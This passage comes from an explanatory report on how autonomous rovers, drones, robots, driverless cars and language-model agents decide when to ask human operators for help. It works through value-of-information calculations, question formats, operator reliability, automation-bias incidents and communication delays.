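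Because the state is hidden, the rover keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. If the belief that the passage is clear starts at 70%, a reply of "clear" from the operator who is right 90% of the time raises it to 95%, and "blocked" lowers it to 21%. A policy assigns an action to every belief, and solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. A question is an action that changes the belief but doesn't move the rubble. In the example with two piles, a solver would find the plan with two questions, because it includes what the second question can add when it calculates the value of the first.

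The model can include the operator too. *HARPS* (2021) treats the person as a sensor with a known accuracy and a known chance of replying, so a query carries a penalty even if no answer comes. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), the hidden state is the supervisor's trust in the robot, either high or low. A request for help can change that trust, which affects how the person behaves afterwards.

One question can also lead to more questions. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) derives a rule that accounts for this. The system should ask if the cost of each use of help is less than the gain in the chance of success divided by the number of extra uses that asking leads to. For example, if asking now raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points but leads to two extra uses of help on average, it is worthwhile only if the cost of each use is equivalent to less than a 10-point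 gain in the chance of success.

The best time to ask depends on what else the machine has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can look for a missing requirement in its records or ask a person who is only sometimes available. In some cases, an agent with other work should ask at once, because it can keep working while it waits, whereas an agent with nothing else to do should try the records first. In one example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person ends up answering from 50% to 75%. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the agent knows all the probabilities.

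### Fixed thresholds

Many systems ask whenever a number crosses a fixed threshold, as KnowNo does with its confidence scores, instead of calculating the value of an answer. An engineer needs only a score that is related to the risk of error and enough past cases to choose the threshold. The rule runs instantly, and anyone can check why the machine asked.

The right cut-offs depend on how much time each choice could lose. If the rover's operator gets busier and asking takes 10 minutes instead of 6, the range in which the rover should ask shrinks from 54–89% to about 69–84%. A rover with the old cut-offs would keep asking some questions that lose more time than they save.

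Dong and colleagues used a guessing game to measure when a question is worth asking. An agent built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases, and a correct disease guess earned ten times as many points as a correct animal guess. When the agent lost 0.01 points per question, the best simple rule was to keep asking until its confidence reached 90%. At 0.05 points, asking exactly five questions did as well as any confidence cut-off they tried. At 0.10, the best cut-off was 50%, and at 0.20 it was best not to ask at all.

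### Planning with explicit costs

A planner takes the cost of asking as an input, so nobody has to retune the planner when that cost changes. In Dong and colleagues' version, the language model estimates how likely each answer is and how each would change its beliefs. The agent then computes the value of each candidate question, subtracts the cost, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive.

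At the three lowest costs, the planner beat every hand-tuned rule, with a lead of 1.36 points when a question cost 0.05. At the two highest costs, it lost to the best of those rules. When a question cost 0.20, the planner scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With correct probabilities, the planner should do worse than that agent only through bad luck, because it stops when no question is worth its cost. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Its confidence was also less well calibrated for diseases, where the stakes were higher, than for animals.

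Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built a planner for a drone that follows spoken instructions, such as to bring medicine to an injured person. The drone has a map of nearby objects, some of which may or may not be obstacles. It decides what to ask in three steps:

1. A language model gives each object a probability of being the target. If more than one is above a threshold, the drone gathers more information, for example by asking the operator.
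2. A search program lists possible routes from shortest to longest, with the uncertain objects that each one assumes are passable. It stops at the first route that needs no such assumption.
3. The planner works out the cheapest series of questions that will show which route to take. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by first solving the smaller ones inside it. Each query costs 10 points, plus 1 for every object it asks about.

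Under these costs, asking about two objects in one message costs 12 points, and asking about them separately costs 22. Combining them costs less unless the first answer has more than a 91% chance of making the second question unnecessary. In one example with a fire, a net and some smoke, the drone asks about the fire and the smoke together but leaves out the net, because the fire is probably an obstacle and, if so, the net is unlikely to matter.

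With this planner, the drone succeeded in all 25 simulated scenarios. It also always succeeded when it asked about everything, but needed more than twice as many queries. When it never asked, it succeeded in 71% of the simple scenarios and 40% of the complex ones. With a real drone in a small indoor arena, the planner needed 1.3 queries on average, compared with 2.7 for asking about everything. The real trial had only three flights, each with a different instruction, so it shows that the system can work but not how reliable it is.

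The planner minimises the cost of questions and ranks routes by length, but it never compares the cost of a question with the flying time the answer might save. It keeps asking until only one route is left. The drone will therefore accept the same cost to ask about a gap in the rubble whether the gap might save ten seconds or ten minutes. A value-of-information rule would let it skip the question and fly the extra ten seconds. Paterson and Fehling's Mars design did weigh the time spent asking against the time it might save.

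Fang and colleagues' planner also treats every answer as true, so a mistaken "yes" could send the drone into an obstacle. Wrong probabilities for the obstacles are less harmful because, although the drone may ask its questions in an inefficient order, it still finds the right route if the answers are correct and its software has marked the uncertain objects as uncertain.

The number of uncertain objects also limits exact planning. Each object can be passable, impassable or unknown, so ten objects give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states of knowledge. Engineers can plan exactly for a handful of objects but have to approximate for more.

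### Learning when to ask

A machine can also learn when to ask from records of what happened when people helped it. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, applied this to an exploring robot whose operator can give it a point to drive to when it stops making progress. They used records of 134 simulated missions and added interventions generated by a model of how novices and experts behave.

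They described the task as a POMDP with two actions, carrying on or sending an alert. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward, rather than writing down the probabilities and solving the POMDP. The network takes recent readings, such as speed, explored area and a map of the surroundings, and estimates the long-run reward of each action. It also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. Because training couldn't test new actions, the method lowers its estimates for actions that were rare in the records.

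Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three alternatives in 100 simulated missions on new maps. The first was a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second applied cut-offs to the network's two predictions of progress. The third was a contextual bandit, which learns the immediate payoff of an alert but ignores later effects. With simulated expert help, the robot explored 232 square metres under the learned policy, 199 under the fixed rule, 219 under the cut-offs and 224 under the bandit. With simulated novices, the corresponding figures were 217, 190, 205 and 206. Most of the gain over the fixed rule therefore came from taking the situation into account, and a smaller part from planning ahead.

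The researchers then had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors while they also checked the labels on objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

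People reported the highest workload when the robot sent no alerts, and several said that alerts spared them from watching it constantly. Their trust in the robot and their ratings of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly between the versions. The trial is good evidence that a learned policy can beat a simple rule about movement, but it didn't include the two stronger alternatives, and most participants were novices. Unlike real operators, the simulated ones also answered every alert immediately.

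### What language models do without a rule

Developers of software agents often let a language model decide when to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested this in dialogues where the model had to work out which object a person meant. With no special training, the model asked in 52% of the cases that needed no question but in only 26% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions offered further help, such as adding an item to the cart, and its answers were no more accurate than those of a version that never asked.

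*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take the penalty for asking into account. Seven openly available models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting the expert carried a points penalty. At the highest penalty, consulting left the model with −0.5 points or less even when the expert was correct, while a wrong answer from the model earned 0. Asking therefore always scored worse than answering, but the models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at that penalty.

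The models asked more often when they were less confident, but they hardly responded to anything else in the calculation. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the rate of free consultations by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual change was between −4 and +6. In four of the models, introducing a small cost made them ask more often. The models correctly identified the larger of two numbers almost every time, but when they had to work out from the stated accuracies and cost whether asking was worthwhile, they chose correctly in only 59–69% of cases. People seem to do better. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), both uncertainty and cost affected whether people preferred to ask or to act, although cost had the smaller effect.

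Training improves these decisions but has side effects. You et al. trained three of the models to make the choice, and the points they lost through bad decisions fell by 59–87% on new questions with similar costs. But the trained models more often made different choices in situations where asking had the same expected score, and one did worse than before training when costs were above the training range. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one of the reinforcement-learning runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice dialogues, even where two or three questions were necessary. It still earned a high reward, so someone watching only the reward could have missed the problem.

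You et al. got a more dependable gain by taking the decision away from the model. In a separate test with eight models, a few lines of ordinary code compared the expected scores and chose between the model's answer and the expert's. This scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than letting the models choose. The code did just as well with only each model's average accuracy as with a confidence score for every question. However, the "expert" was another language model, and a person's accuracy and time are harder to quantify.

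### When the costs are wrong

Every method depends on someone's estimate of what mistakes and interruptions cost. In the rover example, suppose that getting stuck really costs 100 minutes and asking really costs 6, but that the designer enters a wrong figure. The rover then does the following at a passage that is 70% likely to be clear:

| Designer's figures | What the rover does | Average minutes lost |
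|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Asks and follows the answer | 15.8 |
| Getting stuck costs 30 | Enters without asking | 30 |
| Getting stuck costs 1,000 | Takes the detour without asking | 20 |
| Asking costs 12 | Takes the detour without asking | 20 |

If a designer sets the penalty for getting stuck at 1,000 as a precaution, the rover stops asking, though the designer might expect it to ask more. Even a 90% reliable answer of "clear" wouldn't justify entering the passage. The rover avoids getting stuck, but the operator no longer has any say in the route.

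In a learned policy, the costs are harder to see because they are part of the reward. *PACT* (2026), on robots that help people with everyday tasks, gives a robot 1 point for correctly staying silent and −1 for missing a necessary question. A necessary question scores 1 minus the cost of asking, and a needless one loses that cost. Asking therefore gives the higher expected score only when the chance that a question is necessary is above (1 + cost) ÷ 3. Even at zero cost, the robot would do best to stay silent whenever that chance was below a third, because a needless question forfeits the point for correct silence. This could surprise a designer who reasonably expected that setting the cost to zero would make the robot ask whenever it was in doubt.

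Jiang and colleagues' reward has the opposite bias. The robot earns 1 point for progress it makes alone and between 6 and 11 for progress that follows an alert and human help. The reward subtracts nothing for the operator's time if the help works. The learned policy still sent fewer alerts than the fixed rule, but nothing in the reward would make it hold back because the operator was busy.

Designers can't know these costs exactly, but they can work out how far each could be off before the decision changes. If only one figure changes at a time, the rover should still ask as long as asking costs less than 10.2 minutes, or getting stuck costs between about 47 and 240 minutes. A rough estimate is good enough if it falls well inside these limits. If it falls close to one, the designer needs better figures, including a judgement about how many minutes of the operator's time are worth one minute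 for the person who may be trapped.

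## How should the question be put, and how far can the answer be trusted?

The rover's calculation assumed an operator who is right 90% of the time. But an operator's accuracy depends partly on how the rover words the question, what picture it sends and which replies it accepts, so a designer who changes any of these may also change how reliable the answer is.

### Yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions

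A yes/no question takes the least effort to answer, and the reply needs only one bit of data. But the machine must already have worked out the right question to ask. If the rover asks whether it can get through the passage, and the operator sees that it could after pushing a loose plank aside, the operator can't explain this with "yes" or "no".

A multiple-choice question limits the operator to the options the machine offers. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", lets the operator report that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing. Waymo's cars often ask multiple-choice questions, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*.

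An open question, such as "What is in the way?", lets the operator mention the plank. A typed reply takes hundreds of times more data than a "yes" but far less than a camera frame, so bandwidth is rarely a problem. The operator's typing time matters more, and the software then has to work out whether "should be OK on the left" means that the passage is clear.

| Format | Operator's effort | Size of the reply | Likely misunderstanding |
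|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | A look and one press | 1 bit | The operator answers a different question from the one the machine needed |
| Four options | Reading and comparing the options | 2 bits | The right answer isn't on the list |
| Open | Writing a sentence | About 800 bits for 20 words | The machine misreads the reply |

In *HARPS*, a remote operator helps a drone find a moving target by completing partly written sentences. The operator outlines and labels places on a map, and can then report that the target is or is not near, inside or north of one of them, such as a pond. The software turns each outline into a probability map, which it uses to work out what each sentence implies about the target's position. Each label also gives the drone more questions to choose from, which makes planning harder. In tests with people, three of the four runs with the most outlines failed, with the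 drone planning poorly and repeating routes.

### Choosing the most informative question

A machine with several possible questions can rank them by how much uncertainty each would remove. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possibility, and Σ means adding over all of them. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The rover's belief that the passage is clear with probability 0.7 and blocked with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

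To score a question, the machine works out how much entropy would remain after each answer and averages the results. For the operator who is right 90% of the time:

1. "Clear" comes back in 66% of cases. The rover is then 95% sure that the passage is clear, which leaves 0.27 bits.
2. "Blocked" comes back in 34% of cases. The rover then gives the passage a 21% chance of being clear, which leaves 0.73 bits.
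3. The average is about 0.43 bits, so the question removes about 0.46 bits, or roughly half of the rover's uncertainty.

The method is more useful when there are more possibilities. Suppose a trapped person is in one of four rooms, two on the north side of a corridor and two on the south. The operator knows which room, but the rover considers all four equally likely, so it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking "Is it room A?" removes 0.81 bits on average, because the likely answer is "no" and that leaves three rooms. Asking "Is it on the north side?" removes 1 bit, the most that any yes/no question can remove on average. Asking the operator to pick from a list of all four rooms removes both bits in one question.

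Entropy doesn't measure how much depends on the answer. A reply from the operator who is right only 60% of the time can't change the rover's route, but it would still remove about 0.02 bits of the rover's uncertainty. Entropy reduction is therefore a reasonable way to choose between questions when nobody can say how bad each mistake would be, but it can't be used to tell whether any of them is worth asking.

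Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used this method in a robot that helps someone cook without knowing the recipe. In their system, BALI, a language model lists the dishes the person may be making and scores how well each fits what the person has said and done. The robot asks a question when the entropy of that list exceeds a threshold that reflects the burden of interrupting. The threshold is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages asking twice in quick succession. To choose the question, the software estimates how strongly each possible answer is associated with each dish. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled distinguishes oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

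In 967 simulated sessions, the robot named the right dish at 57.5% of steps when it couldn't ask questions, and at 75% or 79% when it could, depending on the language model. It asked roughly two questions per session. Unneeded steps fell from 4.9 per session to 4.1 with the smaller model and 3.1 with the larger one. When the robot had a list of all 30 recipes and records of how to make them, asking questions raised its accuracy from 68% to 95%. The simulated cooks made no mistakes, so the results show how well the robot chose its questions but not how it would cope with bad answers. The real-world test had only three participants, all from the research group.

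The selection method has two weaknesses. BALI decides whether to ask by comparing the burden of asking with its total uncertainty, not with the part a question would remove, so it may interrupt the operator when no available question would help much. It also treats all answers to a question as equally likely. In the four-room example, if the software rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 after each answer, this shortcut gives "Is it room A?" a value of 1.2 bits. That is more than a yes/no answer can remove, so the question ranks above the better one about the north side.

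### How accurate does the operator have to be?

Let *r* be the chance that the operator's answer is right. A rover that follows the answer gets stuck if the passage is blocked and the operator is wrong, which adds 0.3 × (1 − *r*) × 100 minutes on average. It takes the 20-minute detour whenever the operator says "blocked", which adds (0.7 × (1 − *r*) + 0.3 × *r*) × 20 minutes on average. The total is 44 − 38*r* minutes. Without asking, the rover would lose 20 minutes, so the answer is worth 38*r* − 24 minutes.

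With the rover's figures, an answer is therefore worthless if the operator is right between about 37% and 63% of the time. Between about 63% and 79%, the answer helps, but not enough to justify the 6 minutes that asking takes. Below about 37%, answers become useful again if the rover's software accounts for how often the operator is wrong, because the rover can then do the opposite of the advice.

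*HARPS* found the same pattern with simulated operators. An operator who was right 50% of the time helped the drone no more than having no operator, but one who was right 30% of the time still gave useful information because the drone could reverse the answers. The accuracy the drone assumed had no clear effect, though the drone did slightly better when it underrated the operator. Each combination of actual and assumed accuracy had only 50 runs.

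The assumption can matter a great deal when there is one big decision. If the operator's assumed accuracy is 90% and the true figure is 60%, the rover follows the answers and loses about 27 minutes on average, including the time spent asking. It would have lost 20 minutes by taking the detour without asking.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the operator makes. *HARPS* spreads the chance of error evenly over the other possible answers, so an operator who means "east" is assumed to be as likely to report "west" as "north-east", although real people are more likely to confuse neighbouring directions. An alternative is to record how often the operator gives each answer in each situation. For the rover, this takes two numbers, one for clear passages and one for blocked passages.

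### What to send with the question

The rover might send a camera frame with this text: "Picture taken at 14:31. Is the gap on the left at least 60 cm wide? Yes / No / Can't tell. At 14:38 the rover will take the detour." The operator sees the evidence and how old it is, and knows how long there is to look and what will happen if nobody replies.

The time of the picture matters because an answer that fits the picture can be wrong if the scene has since changed. Zoox told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the remote worker's picture was out of date. That protection works only if the car can detect the conflict with its own sensors, and it may have asked for help because it couldn't resolve the situation with them.

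Adding a "can't tell" option improves the answers and has almost no drawback. Suppose the operator can judge 80% of pictures perfectly and has to guess at the rest. If the rover accepts only "yes" or "no", half of the guesses are wrong, so the operator is right 90% of the time, the answer is worth 10.2 minutes, and the rover gets stuck 3% of the time. If the operator can also say "can't tell", and the rover takes the detour in those cases, the answer is worth 11.2 minutes and the rover never gets stuck. *HARPS* suggests also allowing "probably" and "probably not", since people may know something useful without being sure of it.

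A leading question can do more damage. Suppose the rover sends "The passage looks clear. Go through?" and the operator tends to agree. The operator is now right 95% of the time when the passage is clear, but only 60% when it is blocked. Overall accuracy is 84.5%, still above the 79% break-even point, but the extra errors all occur when the passage is blocked, and those lose the most time. The answer saves only 3.7 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to ask. "Is the passage clear or blocked?" takes no longer to read and doesn't suggest an answer.

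This is a problem for designers who want to include the machine's confidence in the query. An operator who sees a figure of 70% can tell that the machine is unsure and the question deserves a careful look, but the figure also suggests an answer. If the operator relies on it, the rover counts its own evidence twice, once in its original belief and again in the reply. *HARPS* assumes that the drone's sensor and the operator make errors independently, but its operators could also watch the drone's video. One solution is to hide the machine's estimate until the operator has answered, then show it if the two disagree, although this takes longer in those cases.

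The picture can mislead in the same way. If the rover crops the frame to the gap in the rubble, the operator can't see that the ceiling above it is sagging. They may correctly answer that the gap is wide enough and still send the rover into danger. A wider frame takes more capacity and more time to study, but it gives the operator a chance to notice a problem the question didn't cover.

### Operators who volunteer information

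An operator who can volunteer information can also report such problems. *HARPS* compared answering a drone's questions with volunteering reports, using 36 people, most of whom had no experience with drones. Each person did three searches of up to 15 minutes, watching the area through seven cameras. In one search, they could only reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to questions such as whether the target was north of the farm. In another, they volunteered reports and the drone asked nothing. In the third, they did both.

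| Arrangement | Searches in which the drone caught the target |
|---|---|
| No operator | 47.5% of 40 |
| Operator answers questions | 77.8% of 36 |
| Operator volunteers information | 88.9% of 36 |
| Both | 97.2% of 36 |

All three arrangements clearly beat the drone on its own. The gap between answering and volunteering is only four searches, which could be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who starts the exchange, because people volunteering information could send much richer messages, such as "The target is inside the mountains", while people answering could only confirm or deny. The result for the two combined is the most useful for a designer, since it suggests that a machine that asks should also accept information it didn't ask for.

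People answered 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some had trouble noticing them. How often people answered had no clear relation to how quickly the drone caught the target. The accuracy of their answers was related to the drone's speed in catching the target, but explained only about 11% of the variation between people.

Some of the wrong reports were helpful. One person put the target inside the wrong area on the map, but this drew the drone in roughly the right direction, and its follow-up questions led it the rest of the way. Another deliberately gave a false report to get the drone away from a town where it kept searching. A model that treats the person as a sensor can't account for a deliberate false report, because a sensor doesn't misreport in order to change what the machine does. Often, though, people who tried to steer the drone did badly. Several were frustrated because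 it seemed to ignore them when it was moving to cut off the target's escape. If the drone had shown them its plan, they might have had less reason to manipulate it.

### Automation bias in air defence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. The best-documented cases come from air defence. The crews sat close to their weapons, but like remote operators they knew the situation mainly from what a machine showed them.

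On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were broad enough to fit the jet's flight path, and the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had held fire.

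The crew also had poor situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the battery and what would happen next). Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Most of the evidence they had for judging the machine's label was therefore the label itself. About ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It called for more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training.

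Operators can also make mistakes when the machine's data is correct. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The main displays didn't show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings. This was not automation bias, since trusting the computer would have helped. A machine's query can fail in the same way if it gives an operator correct evidence but leaves them to work out its meaning under pressure.

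### A wrong answer in Austin

In the school-bus case that Markey's office cited, a Waymo car asked a remote agent a factual question and got the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed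 the bus, at least three of them before the agent answered, and there were no crashes.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account, and it did not explain why the agent said no. The car asked two things at once, so the agent may have thought that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. Two separate questions would have shown which. "No" could also have meant that the agent couldn't see any active signals, and a "can't tell" option would have distinguished that from seeing that they were off. Markey's office suggested that the agent might have had no US driving licence or seen an outdated picture. The first seems less likely for someone working in Michigan, since only Waymo's overseas agents could work with just a local licence.

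Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares its cars' requests for help to phoning a friend, and the company has said that a car can reject the advice it gets. In Austin, the car had stopped on its own, presumably because its software had detected a reason to, but the software then gave more weight to the agent's answer.

Most of what is public about Waymo and school buses concerns a different problem, a software fault that involved no question to a person. The cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way, according to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025, before the Austin case. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate because most of the incidents had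 happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The causes of those later incidents are still unknown, so it would be a mistake to blame them all on remote staff.

### Checking the answer

The machine can check an answer against its own sensor data. In an invented example, a car's software gives a 90% probability that a bus has its signals on, and agents get such questions wrong 1% of the time. If the agent answers "no", there is still an 8% chance that the signals are on. That might be acceptable if a mistake would only cause a short delay, but not if children may be crossing the road. The car should wait, look again or ask a clearer question, even though the agent is far more reliable than the car's software.

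But a machine that overrules its operator whenever they disagree gains nothing by asking. As a compromise, it could immediately accept answers that make it more cautious, and require further evidence before acting on answers that make it less cautious. A car that had stopped for a bus would then need more than one "no" before it drove on. If the first "no" was right, the car would stand still for longer than necessary, possibly in the way of other traffic. The fault in Waymo's recalled software came from an attempt to avoid such delays.

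Asking a second operator is another option, but it is often less useful than it seems. If the rover's first operator says "clear", asking another equally good operator saves only 1.4 minutes on average, which is less than the 6-minute wait. If the first says "blocked", the second can't change the decision, so waiting saves no time.

The case for asking a second operator is stronger when a mistake would cause a long delay. If getting stuck delayed the rover by 1,000 minutes, one "clear" would not justify entering the passage, but two would. Asking both operators at once would save 8.4 minutes on average for a 6-minute wait, but would take up two people. This assumes that their errors are independent. If half of each operator's errors came from a misleading shadow in the picture, both would make those errors together. Two answers of "clear" would then leave a 2.6% chance that the passage was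 blocked, or 26 expected minutes of delay, and the rover should take the detour whatever the operators said. The second operator would be more useful with a picture from another angle.

The machine can also learn how accurate each operator is. *HARPS* used fixed figures, but it describes earlier work by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), whose algorithm estimates both how often people are right and how often they are available. The simplest method is to count correct answers, but this requires checking a lot of answers. An operator who has been right 18 times out of 20 could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%, a range that includes the rover's break-even point of 79%. If the operator kept getting the same share right, it would take about 60 checked answers to be reasonably confident that this operator is worth asking. If accuracy varies with the type of question or the hour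 of the shift, each case needs its own count.

The answers that the machine can check are also a biased sample. If the operator says "clear", the rover drives in and the answer is tested, but if the operator says "blocked", the rover takes the detour and the answer is never checked. An operator with a true accuracy of 75% would be right in 87.5% of the cases that the rover can check, so the rover would keep asking someone whose answers aren't accurate enough to justify the delay. Designers can correct for this by having someone inspect a sample of the avoided passages, or by occasionally sending the operator a question whose answer is already known. Inspections take time, and test questions take up the operator's attention when a real question may be waiting.

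## What should the machine do when the data link is slow, narrow or lost?

An answer helps only if it arrives while the machine can still use it. Suppose the rover spends 6 minutes asking its question, whether or not a reply comes, and takes the detour if no reply arrives in time. A timely answer saves 10.2 minutes, not counting the time spent asking, so if it arrives with probability *p*, asking saves 10.2*p* − 6 minutes on average. Asking therefore saves 2.16 minutes when *p* is 80%, breaks even at about 59%, and loses 0.9 minutes at 50%.

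The result also depends on what the rover does when no answer comes. If it entered the passage instead of taking the detour, the gain at 80% would shrink from 2.16 minutes to 0.16.

### A time budget for one query

The 6 minutes might break down like this:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Preparing the picture and the question | 5 |
| Sending them | 10 |
| Waiting for the operator to notice | 200 |
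| Looking at the picture and reading | 60 |
| Deciding | 60 |
| Returning the answer | 1 |
| Checking that the answer still applies | 24 |
| Total | 360 |

These figures are invented, but they show why a faster link may not help much. Doubling its speed would save about 5 seconds, while an alarm that halved the time the operator takes to notice the query would save 100. If other machines share the operator, the query may also have to wait while the operator answers theirs.

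On a narrow link, most of the delay comes from sending the picture. The table assumes a picture of 10 megabits and a link that carries 1 megabit per second. At 10,000 bits per second, the same picture would take about 17 minutes to send, which is too long for the answer to be worth the wait. The rover could shrink the picture to a hundredth of its size and send it in 10 seconds, but the operator may then be unable to judge the rubble. A 20-word description would take less than a tenth of a second, but the same software that couldn't judge the passage would have to write it.

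### What different links allow

Physics sets a minimum delay for each kind of link. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come back down. Radio fades quickly in seawater, so underwater vehicles often use sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second and takes 2 seconds to cover 3 kilometres.

The table adds the time needed to send the rover's 10-megabit picture. The link capacities are illustrative round numbers, because real ones vary widely with equipment, distance and conditions.

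| Link | Travel time, question plus answer | Assumed capacity (bits per second) | Time to send the picture | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car on a mobile network | 0.2–0.5 s | 5 million | 2 s | Anything that can wait for a person to look, with video if needed |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.5 s | 1 million | 10 s | Questions with a still picture |
| Underwater sound, 3 km | 4 s | 5,000 | 33 min | Short text or a choice from an agreed list |
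| Mars | 6–45 min | 10,000 | 17 min | Plans for the coming hours or day |

The figures for cars are those the companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility reported a one-way latency of 100 to 140 milliseconds and Nuro reported 200. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. The office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

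The two tasks differ in how quickly the person's input goes out of date. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver's steering may already be wrong when it arrives. The answer "that road is closed" will probably stay true for several minutes. A designer therefore has to compare the whole delay, including the person's thinking time, with how fast the scene can change.

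On Mars, the planning routine can add far more delay than the signal's travel time. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who had worked on the Curiosity rover, six of them also on Perseverance. The teams start from the rover's latest data, agree on its exact activities, and send commands that often cover one Martian day. A question that arrives with the day's data may therefore be answered in the next day's plan. The researchers also found that operators had trouble putting the intent behind a plan into words, a difficulty that should grow as rovers make more decisions alone. If a plan doesn't include the reason scientists want a picture of a rock, the rover can't easily choose a substitute when something blocks the view.

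Farther out, the delay can reach several hours, and a probe in an ocean under a moon's ice might have almost no contact with Earth. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) lists conditions under which NASA sees a need for decisions on board, including when decisions must be made faster than the link allows or need more data than the spacecraft can send home. Maranto tested a language model as the controller of a simulated spacecraft and found that its planning got worse as missions became more complex, so a machine that has to decide alone may still decide badly.

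### Stale answers

An answer becomes outdated if the scene changes after the rover takes the picture, for instance because more rubble falls. The rover can also match an answer to the wrong question. If it gives up on one passage, asks about another, and then receives a late "yes" to the first question, it may drive into the second passage.

The remedy is to bind each answer to the question, place and time for which the operator gave it. The rover gives every query its own number and an expiry time, and the operator's software copies both into the reply. Before acting, the rover checks that:

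1. the number matches a question that is still open
2. the answer hasn't expired, counting from when the camera took the picture and not from when the reply arrived
3. the rover is still where it was, and a new scan matches the old one
4. it hasn't already used the answer.

If the rover measures the answer's age on its own clock, an error in the operator's clock does no harm. In its letter to Markey, May Mobility mentions similar controls to prevent its system from executing anything that has expired.

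The calculation that gives the value of the answer can also give its expiry time. When the operator who is right 90% of the time says "clear", the probability that the passage is clear is about 95%. Entering is better than the detour while that probability is above 80%. If a clear passage has a 1% chance of becoming blocked in each minute, and the rover can't detect the change itself, the probability falls to 80% after about 17 minutes, so the rover should no longer enter on the basis of a "clear" older than that.

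After an outage, old messages may also arrive in a burst and out of order. Chan, Santry and Hawkins discuss this problem for military networks in *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*. If a commander's system loads a platoon's position reports in the wrong order, the map may show the platoon moving in a direction it never took. The paper recommends timestamps and a policy on which data to send first in case the link fails again. The rover should send a fresh picture and any open question before an hour of stored video.

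### Taking a decision back

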